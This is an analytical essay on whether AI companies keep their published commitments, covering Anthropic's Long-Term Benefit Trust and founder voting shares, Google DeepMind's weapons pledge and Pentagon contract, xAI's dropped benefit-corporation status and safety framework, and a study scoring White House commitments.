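Amodei and his colleagues decided both to drop Anthropic's promise to pause training and to refuse the Pentagon's terms. Eventually they will be succeeded by people whose records nobody can study yet. Anthropic addresses this problem with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. It is the most elaborate arrangement any AI company has built to make its mission outlast its leaders. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it added a second arrangement, which gives its seven co-founders a majority of the shareholders' votes.

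### The 2023 design

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that directors tend to put shareholders' money first because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, so its directors could also weigh the public's interests, but the public had no way to make them do so. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", with a vote on directors and no interest in profit.

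Anthropic gave the trust the power to elect directors through a new class of shares, Class T, which only the trust holds. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the arrangement, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that Class T would at first elect one of the company's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. The company called the trust an experiment, and the slow start gave it time to correct mistakes.

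Most trusts exist for particular beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The LTBT is a purpose trust, so its trustees must instead pursue an aim, which they share with Anthropic, of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company can enforce the trust's rules, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. Members of the public apparently can't, although the trust exists largely for their benefit.

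Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. Under the original rules, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) adds that they must give the board's nominating committee advance notice. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* So managers can argue against a candidate but don't appear to have a veto.

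The design also addresses a weakness that OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023, when they depended on Altman for most of their information. According to Morley and colleagues, the LTBT's trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, though Anthropic can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential data or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic must also warn the trustees before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. These rights are stronger than any OpenAI's old board is known to have had, but the trustees still need to know what information to request.

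### Empty seats

The trust gained its powers on schedule, but it has often left seats empty. Jason Matheny, who ran the research institute RAND, stepped down as a trustee in December 2023, and Christiano followed in April 2024. Anthropic said the trustees would elect replacements "in due course", according to a comment on the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. In the meantime, the trust had three members instead of the five it was designed for. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a reading of an earlier version of the company's charter, pointed out that the trust was also slow to replace a director who had left the board.

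In February 2026 the trust gained the right to elect four of seven directors, ahead of the 2027 deadline. In April it filled the fourth seat by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, who held another of the trust's seats, resigned in May. On 7 October the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trustees had still not replaced him.

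That vacancy left three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom it hadn't, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. One of the other three, Yasmin Razavi, represented investors, so Amodei and his sister couldn't count on her vote. But for more than four months the trust lacked the majority it was legally entitled to, while Anthropic prepared its share sale and the founders' new voting rights.

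*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and one empty seat at the time of the filing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair and the only one of the first five trustees still serving. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined in June 2026, and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

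The trust's directors that autumn were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. The other three seats belong to Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a third person whom Anthropic had not named when Reuters saw a draft of the filing in September.

None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety. Christiano, a former trustee, had, but he now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." Choosing directors is a governance job, and someone who ran a central bank has practice in resisting pressure from markets and politicians. But the trustees also have to notice when a director accepts a safety report too easily, which is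 harder without technical knowledge.

### Five classes of stock

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to give the founders voting control. The terms became public on 26 October in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale closed on 20 November at $83 a share, so the terms are now in force.

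| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors, now four of seven |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
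| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on "certain limited matters" |

According to Zinner, Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4%, but neither has an ordinary vote it could use to pressure the company. Large investors that are also suppliers could still apply pressure through their contracts, which set when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Anthropic owed about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year from October 2026, mostly for computing power and infrastructure. Zinner notes that nobody has shown that a supplier has used these contract rights as leverage. But Microsoft's power over OpenAI in 2023 came mainly from the servers it provided, and Microsoft didn't need a vote on OpenAI's board to use that power.

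### What the founders' share can and can't do

If Anthropic's founders propose something and every Class A shareholder votes against it, the proposal still passes by 50.1% to 49.9%. Issuing more Class A stock doesn't change this, because the Class F share always carries 50.1% of the vote. Anthropic warns buyers that they generally can't affect a vote "regardless of how they vote".

The founders' economic stake is much smaller than their voting control. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and a founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the Class F share. Giving away stock weakens their financial reason to put profit first, but it also means they could make a very bad decision and bear little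 of the loss.

A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the Class F vote, so four people can control it (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't one of them.

If no majority of the founders agrees on a proposal, their Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders decide the matter. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40 and the proposal passes. Seven founders voting yes or no can't tie unless one abstains, so this rule will probably matter more once one of them has left.

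A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), which carries the Reuters report on the draft filing. The Class F share disappears once there have been fewer than three members for 90 days. Until then, majority rule applies, so if only three members were left, two could direct 50.1% of the vote. Reuters also mentions the founders' "successors", which suggests that the arrangement could outlast the founders' careers. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, guesses that it could end in five years or in thirty.

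Shareholders elect three directors in the general vote and the trust elects the other four, so the founders can't use their 50.1% of that vote to install or remove a majority of the board. Because boards appoint and dismiss chief executives, the trust's four directors could, on paper, dismiss Amodei even if every shareholder other than the trust objected.

In practice the trust's four directors would need to be almost unanimous. If one of them sided with the other three directors, the dismissal would fail by four votes to three. If each of the four independently had a hypothetical 80% chance of voting to dismiss a chief executive who had broken an important promise, all four would do so only 41% of the time. The trustees could replace a director who refused, but that would take time, and in 2023 OpenAI's directors lost control in less than a week.

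*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the filing, trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors and offer advice, but the directors use their own judgement.

### Who can overrule the trustees

From the beginning, Anthropic allowed a supermajority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' agreement. It called this a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power. Reports before the filing put it at 85%.

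Outsiders had trouble checking this. In the charter in force in early October, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. So loops inferred that the override provision must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. Overruling the trust is probably one of the "limited matters" on which holders of Class E stock can vote, since those shares have no claim on profits and employees would otherwise have no special role in such a decision.

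The change moves power from investors to people who work at Anthropic. Under the 85% rule, investors who owned enough voting stock could have ended the trust even if some or all of the founders objected. If Anthropic had kept that rule and counted the new Class F votes, the founders could have reached 85% with the support of about 70% of Class A votes, while outside investors could not have exceeded 49.9%. Under the arrangement Mowshowitz describes, the founders instead need the support of their staff.

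How well this protects the trust depends on the employees. Anthropic recruited many of them because they worry about AI, and they might well refuse if the founders tried to abolish the trust to release a dangerous model. But they also report to the founders, and many presumably own stock that would gain from a faster release. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023, when their only power was to threaten to leave. Anthropic's employees also have a formal vote.

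KSL reports that if the trust lost its Class T share, or the share passed to someone with no duty to the mission, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. Anthropic would then be an ordinary public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider the public but don't answer to anyone who represents it.

### How the trustees have used their power

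There is no public record of the trustees overruling Anthropic's managers. Most of the evidence is about consultation. Anthropic has to consult the trustees on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and has reportedly consulted them about model launches too. The trustees reportedly supported the decision to restrict Mythos Preview, but management did too, so this doesn't show what would happen if they disagreed.

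Anthropic's change of position on security counts against the trust. In 2023 Anthropic said the trust might, for example, make sure that leaders had an incentive to protect models with "nation-state level security" instead of racing to be first to market. In February 2026 Anthropic made that kind of security a recommendation for the whole industry and wouldn't promise to follow it alone. The trustees may have been persuaded that the old goal was unrealistic, which is a defensible view, but none of them publicly objected, resigned in protest or explained why the change was acceptable.

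The lack of visible conflict is hard to interpret. Managers who expect the trustees to object may drop a plan before anyone hears of it, or trustees who expect to lose may never object, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. OpenAI has disclosed a little more, because Kolter testified that its safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Outsiders would learn more about the trust from a similar count at Anthropic, even without the reasons, than from the trustees' biographies.

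### Ben & Jerry's and the case for a kill switch

Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter compare Anthropic with the only two other for-profit businesses they know of that gave people the power to override investors to protect the company's purpose. They call these people mission guardians. Their paper is named after the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Gioino (2026) describes their argument and interviews Fried in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

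When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. They chose their own successors, and Unilever couldn't easily remove them. For two decades any disagreements stayed private. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, although Unilever objected.

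Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and American states sold almost $1 billion of their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. The company's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, though the dispute was probably not the only cause, since Unilever sells many other products. In 2022 it overrode the directors and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to the brand there, the outcome they had tried to prevent. It later spun off its ice cream business.

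Fried sees the same pattern in the failed dismissal of Altman. He told Gioino that OpenAI's directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it." In both cases the guardians had strong legal powers, used them suddenly, and provoked people who had other ways to fight back.

This is why Fried thinks investors' power to remove guardians can help the mission. It gives guardians a reason to negotiate and investors less reason to look for a more destructive way out. In the interview with Gioino, he predicted that guardians would drop a plan if investors strongly opposed it. He also prefers Anthropic's arrangement because the trust elects only a majority of the board, while OpenAI's Foundation appoints all of it, and because some board decisions need a supermajority. He still thinks the trust could slow the company down, and he would want to see it work for 10 or 15 years before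 considering it proven.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* starts from the same fact and draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that if shareholders can overrule, change or abolish the trust, Anthropic hasn't shown that the trust could do anything they dislike. This objection is strong where the stakes are highest, although "powerless" goes too far, because a limited power is still a power and a supermajority is difficult to organise.

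Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the trust would cost investors $8 billion in legal trouble, resignations and bad publicity. They would accept a safety delay that cost them $5 billion, so the trustees could insist on it, but they would remove the trust to avoid one that cost $20 billion. The trust would therefore protect only promises that cost investors less than $8 billion to keep. In the inequality K < P + W, the trust adds to P, the penalty for dropping a promise, but only until removing the trust becomes cheaper than keeping the promise.

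Fried's explanation of the first two failures is plausible but rests on very few cases. The Ben & Jerry's directors took a position on a territorial conflict, which has little in common with deciding whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's directors might also have done better with more preparation. The evidence that a kill switch would have helped is weaker still, because neither company had one and nobody has tried to use Anthropic's.

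Fried also gave his interview in June, when outside investors still seemed to have the power to remove the trustees. By November, the founders and employees apparently had it. Part of his argument still holds, because the trustees still have a reason to avoid a fight they would lose. But the trustees are supposed to supervise the company's managers, who can help remove them under this arrangement.

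### Whether the founders have to be trusted after all

*What should I say publicly about accountability*, a forum post by a business ethics professor, calls the LTBT the best mechanism left for holding AI founders to their stated missions. The professor admits this is faint praise, and worries that the founders' control may in effect exceed the trust's power. Legally, this worry is only partly right, because the trust still elects four directors and the founders can't remove it alone. In practice, it is probably right for now. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei and the other six founders left with him, Anthropic would lose several of the people who run its research and computing operations, and many employees might follow. The directors would face much the same choice that OpenAI's directors did.

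Founder control does protect some promises. When Amodei delayed Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks in November, no investor had the votes to replace him or reverse the decision. At an ordinary public company, shareholders who wanted the model sooner could have threatened to vote out the directors. The Class F share removes that threat, which lowers K, what a leader stands to lose by keeping a promise. The founders still have to think about competitors, suppliers and the share price.

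The founders would also be protected if they decided to break a promise, because shareholders who bought stock for Anthropic's safety commitments couldn't outvote them either. The trust would be the main internal check, but the founders might persuade the employees to help remove it. So as long as the founders stay united, whether Anthropic keeps an expensive promise depends mostly on W, the weight they give to keeping their word.

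The founders do at least have to act as a group, since no single person controls the Class F share. If each founder independently had a 60% chance of opposing a bad decision, at least four of the seven would oppose it about 71% of the time. The real improvement over a single founder is probably smaller, because the founders are close and may share blind spots. All seven left OpenAI together, two of them are siblings, and they have stayed united for more than five years.

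The trust's voting power grows relative to the founders' as founders leave, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have gone. Until then, the trustees could show their independence by filling their empty seats promptly and, if the occasion arose, by electing a director whom the founders opposed. Anthropic could help people who rely on the trust judge how much protection it offers by publishing the trust agreement and stating plainly what vote would end the trust.

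## Assurances that depended on the owner at Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic's founders hold a majority of their company's general vote. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and led it until August 2026, never had that kind of power there because Google has owned the laboratory since 2014. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2023 and has run it since. Both men warned for years that AI could be catastrophic, and Hassabis helped persuade Musk of the danger. According to *The control key* (2023), Hassabis told Musk during a visit to Musk's rocket factory that superintelligent machines might dispose of humanity. Musk decided he might be right and put $5 million into DeepMind to monitor its work.

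### What DeepMind's founders got from Google

*Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reports that Google agreed to set up an ethics board as part of its purchase of DeepMind. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner) quotes Hassabis as saying that the agreement also ruled out using DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". Facebook had wanted the company too, so the founders were in a good position to ask for these terms.

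The founders lost most of that leverage when they sold, because they became employees of the company they would have had to hold to the agreement. Members of the public had no obvious way to enforce it. The Guardian reported in 2017 that DeepMind had consistently refused to say who sat on the ethics board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met, even though senior DeepMind staff cited the board as one of the ways the company was trying to lead on ethics. The board may have done useful work in private, but outsiders cannot tell whether Google kept this promise.

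Hassabis and his co-founders then tried to get a stronger arrangement. Ten people familiar with his career at Google told Reuters (2025) that the founders wanted to shield DeepMind from corporate interference, and that Hassabis worked for several years to spin it off or at least have it operate independently. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, lists a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups among the options.

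Google ended the talks in April 2021. Hassabis told his staff on a video call, and said that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work (Fudzilla (2021), drawing on The Wall Street Journal). DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was to join the board. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google, already had a seat. In 2019, Google had created an eight-member council of outsiders that was supposed to meet four times that year, but cancelled it after just over a week because of a controversy over several members (Piper (2019), *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*).

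The failed talks count in Hassabis's favour because he spent years seeking a structure that would have limited what Google could do with the technology. Independence would also have given him more power, so his motives may have been mixed, but the proposal was much more than a statement of good intentions. Google was paying for the research, which gave it an ordinary reason to refuse.

Hassabis later told his biographer that he had first wanted to ensure safety in a "trustless" way, one that didn't depend on anyone's goodwill. He came to think it was better to build trust and take part in the discussion when safety questions came up. Turner points out in a longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, that Hassabis reached this view only after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had refused the trustless approach.

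Hassabis has a serious argument for relying on an executive inside the company rather than a board of overseers. He expected a board to fail "when it came to the crunch", and OpenAI's directors did lose their fight with Sam Altman in 2023. Turner replies that an executive faces the same crunch with less transparency and worse incentives, including shares in the company and friendships with the people he would have to oppose.

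### The weapons pledge

Google made its best-known promise about AI in response to employee protests. In 2018 it was working on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Pichai then published AI principles that listed uses Google would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, the list included surveillance that violated international norms and weapons whose main purpose was to injure people.

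The same year, DeepMind signed a separate pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, also signed it personally.

The principles seem to have had some effect at first. Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract that autumn, and Turner credits the principles. Google cited them at the time, but it also said it lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may have been unable to win the contract anyway.

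On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced the new version in a post. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security" (Fortune, 2025). Days later Hassabis said that "our values and our intent has not changed", and that the benefits of a use would have to substantially outweigh the risks (Axios, *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025).

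In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the old military restriction to build AGI. He said no, arguing that the world had become more dangerous and DeepMind needed to work with governments, but "Nothing's changed about our principles." Turner says this is inconsistent with having just removed the prohibitions. Hassabis may have meant that Google still weighed harms against benefits as carefully as before. But employees and customers could tell from the old list that certain uses were prohibited, and they can't know that in advance from a promise to weigh each case.

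Google amended this pledge by publishing new principles more than a year before it signed the contract that would have tested the old ones. Hassabis was less candid about the change than Anthropic was about its own, because he defended it by denying that anything important had changed.

The 2014 sale term is harder to classify. TIME's interviewer told Hassabis that militaries, including those of the United States and Israel, were buying DeepMind technology. Google broke the term if it was still in force, but Google and the founders could have privately agreed to end it, and neither has published the agreement.

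### Google's Pentagon contract

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Anthropic had refused the same demand two months earlier. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes the contract, under which the models "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, or for mass surveillance inside the United States, unless people keep appropriate oversight and control. But the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful decisions.

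Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks this isn't the ban on those uses that some reports described, because "should not" places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. He also reads the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that interfere with a lawful use. IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* reports that Google told Business Insider the agreement amended an existing contract.

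Turner had spent weeks trying to stop Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a review body, and sent it to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it. They referred Turner to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but told him not to expect an answer for months. Meanwhile, senior managers had assured employees that Google wouldn't accept the Pentagon's terms. Turner learned from a group chat late at night that Google had accepted them.

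He resigned without another job to go to, so he doesn't profit from a competitor's success, and in that respect he is an unusually good witness. But he was campaigning against the deal and couldn't see what happened above him. He infers from the lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to resign, but Dean may have threatened to without success, or Hassabis may have argued against the contract in private. Neither man has publicly explained how the contract fits the pledge he signed in 2018.

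Google also withdrew from a Pentagon project on controlling swarms of drones, which is evidence that it still has limits. The Next Web describes the project as a direct weapons application that Google's ethics review could not approve. Turner accepts that this review is sometimes effective. But the review can only stop a project if Google knows its purpose, and the classified contract doesn't require the Pentagon to tell Google what it is using Gemini for. For the same reason, outsiders can't tell whether Hassabis's personal pledge has been broken.

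Employees had much less influence than in 2018. More than 600 signed a letter opposing the deal, but Google went ahead. Between 2018 and the deal, Google had fired more than two dozen people who protested against its work for the Israeli government, and layoffs across the industry had weakened employees' bargaining position. Staff anger had supplied much of the penalty P, in the inequality K < P + W, that led to the weapons pledge. As that anger became easier to ignore, P fell and the pledge became easier to drop.

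Some of DeepMind's London staff are trying to restore that penalty through a union. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that they want the 2018 pledge back, an independent ethics body, and a right to refuse work on moral grounds. 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted supported the bid, but the vote didn't include all staff. Google replied that the request was at an early stage and that the company valued constructive dialogue.

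### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Hassabis can't blame the owner so easily for this smaller failure, because his own division made the model and was responsible for its safety documents. Google had promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report on every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering its safety tests and the model's limitations. In Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include assessing a model's risks before deployment and explaining how outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports the omission and sets out both promises.

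A Google product director said on 3 April that the release was "experimental". By then Google had already given the model to all its free users, saying it wanted to get it into more people's hands as soon as possible. Google published a short model card, a summary of how a company built and tested a model, 22 days after the release. A fuller, 17-page version followed on 28 April. Fortune reported that Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the first model card "meager".

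In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and say when they tested. PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, argued in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google had violated the spirit of its promise on assessment. It also argued that Google had explicitly broken its promise on outside involvement by not answering reporters who asked whether governments had tested the model.

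Google answered that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", the British government's AI Security Institute. It told TIME that three other outside groups had also received Gemini 2.5 Pro, but added that it had given the model to the institute only after the release. The reply was literally true, but a reader of the first half would probably have assumed that the institute had tested the model before its release.

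PauseAI's case is stronger for some promises than for others. Google may have kept the commitment on assessment, since it asks companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate" and Google says it ran its own tests before release. The promise to explain outsiders' involvement set no deadline, but Google named its testers only after five months and a public complaint. The White House promise is the clearest failure. A report on a release seems to have little point if the company can publish it whenever it likes. If the report was due at release, Google was in breach for 22 days, or 34 if the first model card had too little detail to count.

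Keeping the promise would have taken little effort. Google said it had already run the tests, so it only had to write up the results or delay the release by a few weeks. A rival might have gained some attention in that time, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a fifth of a company's computing power. The delay suggests that DeepMind treated an easy promise as a low priority, which reflects more on how well Hassabis ran the laboratory than on his honesty.

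### Musk's warnings and xAI's legal form

Musk's public record on AI safety before 2023 was longer than almost any other executive's. The programme for a January 2015 Future of Life Institute conference lists him as a speaker on the prospect of an intelligence explosion. He co-founded OpenAI later that year, partly because he was worried about Google. He has said that Google's co-founder Larry Page, who then had most of the world's AI researchers working for him, "did not care about AI safety" (Fortune (2023)). In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

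By then Musk had started a competitor. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's business register, dates X.AI Corp.'s formation to 9 March 2023, 13 days before the letter came out. He didn't strictly contradict himself, because the letter called for a pause by everyone, which never happened, and xAI's first model was weaker than GPT-4. But anyone who took his signature as a sign that he would hold back would have been wrong.

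Much of this record concerns AI that other people controlled. Musk invested in DeepMind to watch it, criticised Page for his attitude, and sued OpenAI over its mission. There was less evidence about how he would restrain himself, and the best evidence was discouraging. If Altman's testimony is right, Musk wanted full control of OpenAI's for-profit arm in 2017 and wouldn't sign a promise to give it up later.

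He did make xAI a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, which was supposed to restrain the company. Its purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required an annual outside assessment and a public report on the company's impact. Researchers who later looked for such a report from xAI didn't find one.

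xAI had dropped the status by 9 May 2024, as TipRanks' *Elon Musk's xAI secretly changed its public benefit corporation status* reports from a CNBC investigation. The company made no announcement. The public found out in August 2025, when CNBC described records that a legal advocacy group had uncovered. In May 2025, a year after the change, Musk's own lawyer was still describing xAI as a PBC in his suit against OpenAI. The lawyer seems not to have known.

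Anyone who joined xAI or bought its shares in late 2024 because of its public purpose could have learned of the change only by searching the Nevada register. If xAI failed to publish a report that was due while it still had the status, it also broke a legal duty. The company didn't respond to questions about the change.

The practical loss may have been small, because benefit corporation laws generally leave enforcement to shareholders and directors. A resident near xAI's data centre in Memphis, where the company began running gas turbines that summer, couldn't have sued under the old status. The public mainly lost information, since an annual report would have given the company's critics something to check.

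### xAI's safety framework

Less than two weeks after it stopped being a benefit corporation, xAI signed the same Seoul commitments as Google. These required a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. That month xAI published a draft, which applied only to models not yet in development, and said it would issue a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, 10 May, and released Grok 4 on 9 July without a finished framework or a safety report.

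xAI's finished framework is dated 20 August, more than three months after the deadline the company had promised to meet. Its model card for Grok 4 has the same date, six weeks after the model's release, although TIME was still reporting on 29 August that no safety report existed. xAI then did better for a while, publishing model cards for Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November at about the time it released them.

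Musk's own account of what makes AI safe has little to do with written policies. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he argued that an AI that was trying to understand the universe would want to preserve humanity because a world with people in it is more interesting. He has since put most weight on truthfulness. The August framework tests this with MASK, a public benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. xAI requires a dishonesty rate below 50% for deployment. A model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass, so a company could keep this promise without giving up anything.

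xAI merged with X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and the combined company didn't restore the benefit status. In February 2026 SpaceX, his rocket company, bought it. Grok's safety promises now belong to one part of a much larger business with no public benefit purpose in its charter, and Musk has voting control there too. He can still rewrite the framework, but he can't simply abandon it, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one.

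### What control does to a forecast

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest laboratory head would keep a certain promise 90% of the time and an unreliable one 40% of the time. If no owner can cancel the promise, knowing which head is in charge changes the forecast by 50 percentage points. If an owner would cancel it 70% of the time whoever runs the laboratory, the promise survives 27% of the time under the honest head and 12% under the unreliable one. The promise is still more than twice as likely to survive under the honest head, but the difference is only 15 points, and it will probably fail under either.

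A leader's integrity predicts little about a promise that someone else can cancel, but this explains only part of DeepMind's record. It explains the independence talks well, because Hassabis wanted the restraint and Google, which didn't, got its way. It explains the weapons pledge less well, because Hassabis put his name to its removal and defended it afterwards. He may have changed his mind about military work, or he may have lost an argument and loyally presented the result. Outsiders can't tell which, and that is a problem for anyone who relies on a respected employee of a large company. It hardly explains the late Gemini report at all, since nobody has shown that Google's management stopped him from publishing it.

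Personal trust also doesn't pass to a successor, so anyone who had relied on Hassabis's judgement had to assess Koray Kavukcuoglu's when he took over the day-to-day running of DeepMind in August 2026. Hassabis became chairman, and Kavukcuoglu reported to Pichai (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026)). Kavukcuoglu wrote that the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change" and that the laboratory had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". Hassabis returned to the idea of outside checks that year, when he proposed a standards body.

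xAI had no owner above its founder, so Musk's character should have been a much better guide to whether the company would keep its promises. It was, if you judged him by the 2017 negotiations instead of his speeches. His warnings may well have been sincere, but someone who fears what other people will do with AI can still want no limits on himself. The fear may even encourage this, because someone who thinks he is the safest person to have the technology will see little reason to accept limits.

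xAI also shows that a company can quietly drop a legal form it chose for itself, though it isn't certain that Musk did so with his own votes. Nevada ordinarily requires the holders of two-thirds of the votes to agree before a benefit corporation gives up its status. xAI hasn't said how the vote went, so Musk may have needed other investors, who evidently didn't object or tell anyone. OpenAI had a harder time changing its structure because a charity sat at the top of it, and two attorneys general could go to court on the public's behalf.

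On the day Hassabis changed jobs, Dean left Google to start a company called Discovery Loop. Turner thinks his departure honoured his 2018 pledge, but says there is no public evidence that the Pentagon contract was the reason. Google is an investor in Discovery Loop and its cloud provider. The company is a public benefit corporation, and Dean says it might make decisions that aren't in its purest financial interests. Its investors and recruits could ask now who has the votes to end its public benefit status, and whether the company would have to tell them.

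## Comparing companies' records on their published commitments

Four companies are too few to show whether promises generally hold better under leaders with good records. Several groups have scored more companies against a common list of promises or practices. None set out to study leaders, but their scores can be compared with leaders' reputations.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments covered testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting their weights from theft, publishing reports on new models, and aims less closely related to safety, such as supporting research on climate change. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

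In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the commitments, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each. They used only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports.

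One commitment was to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. To score 1, a company had to publicly identify such a team, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection, a chatbot company, scored 1.

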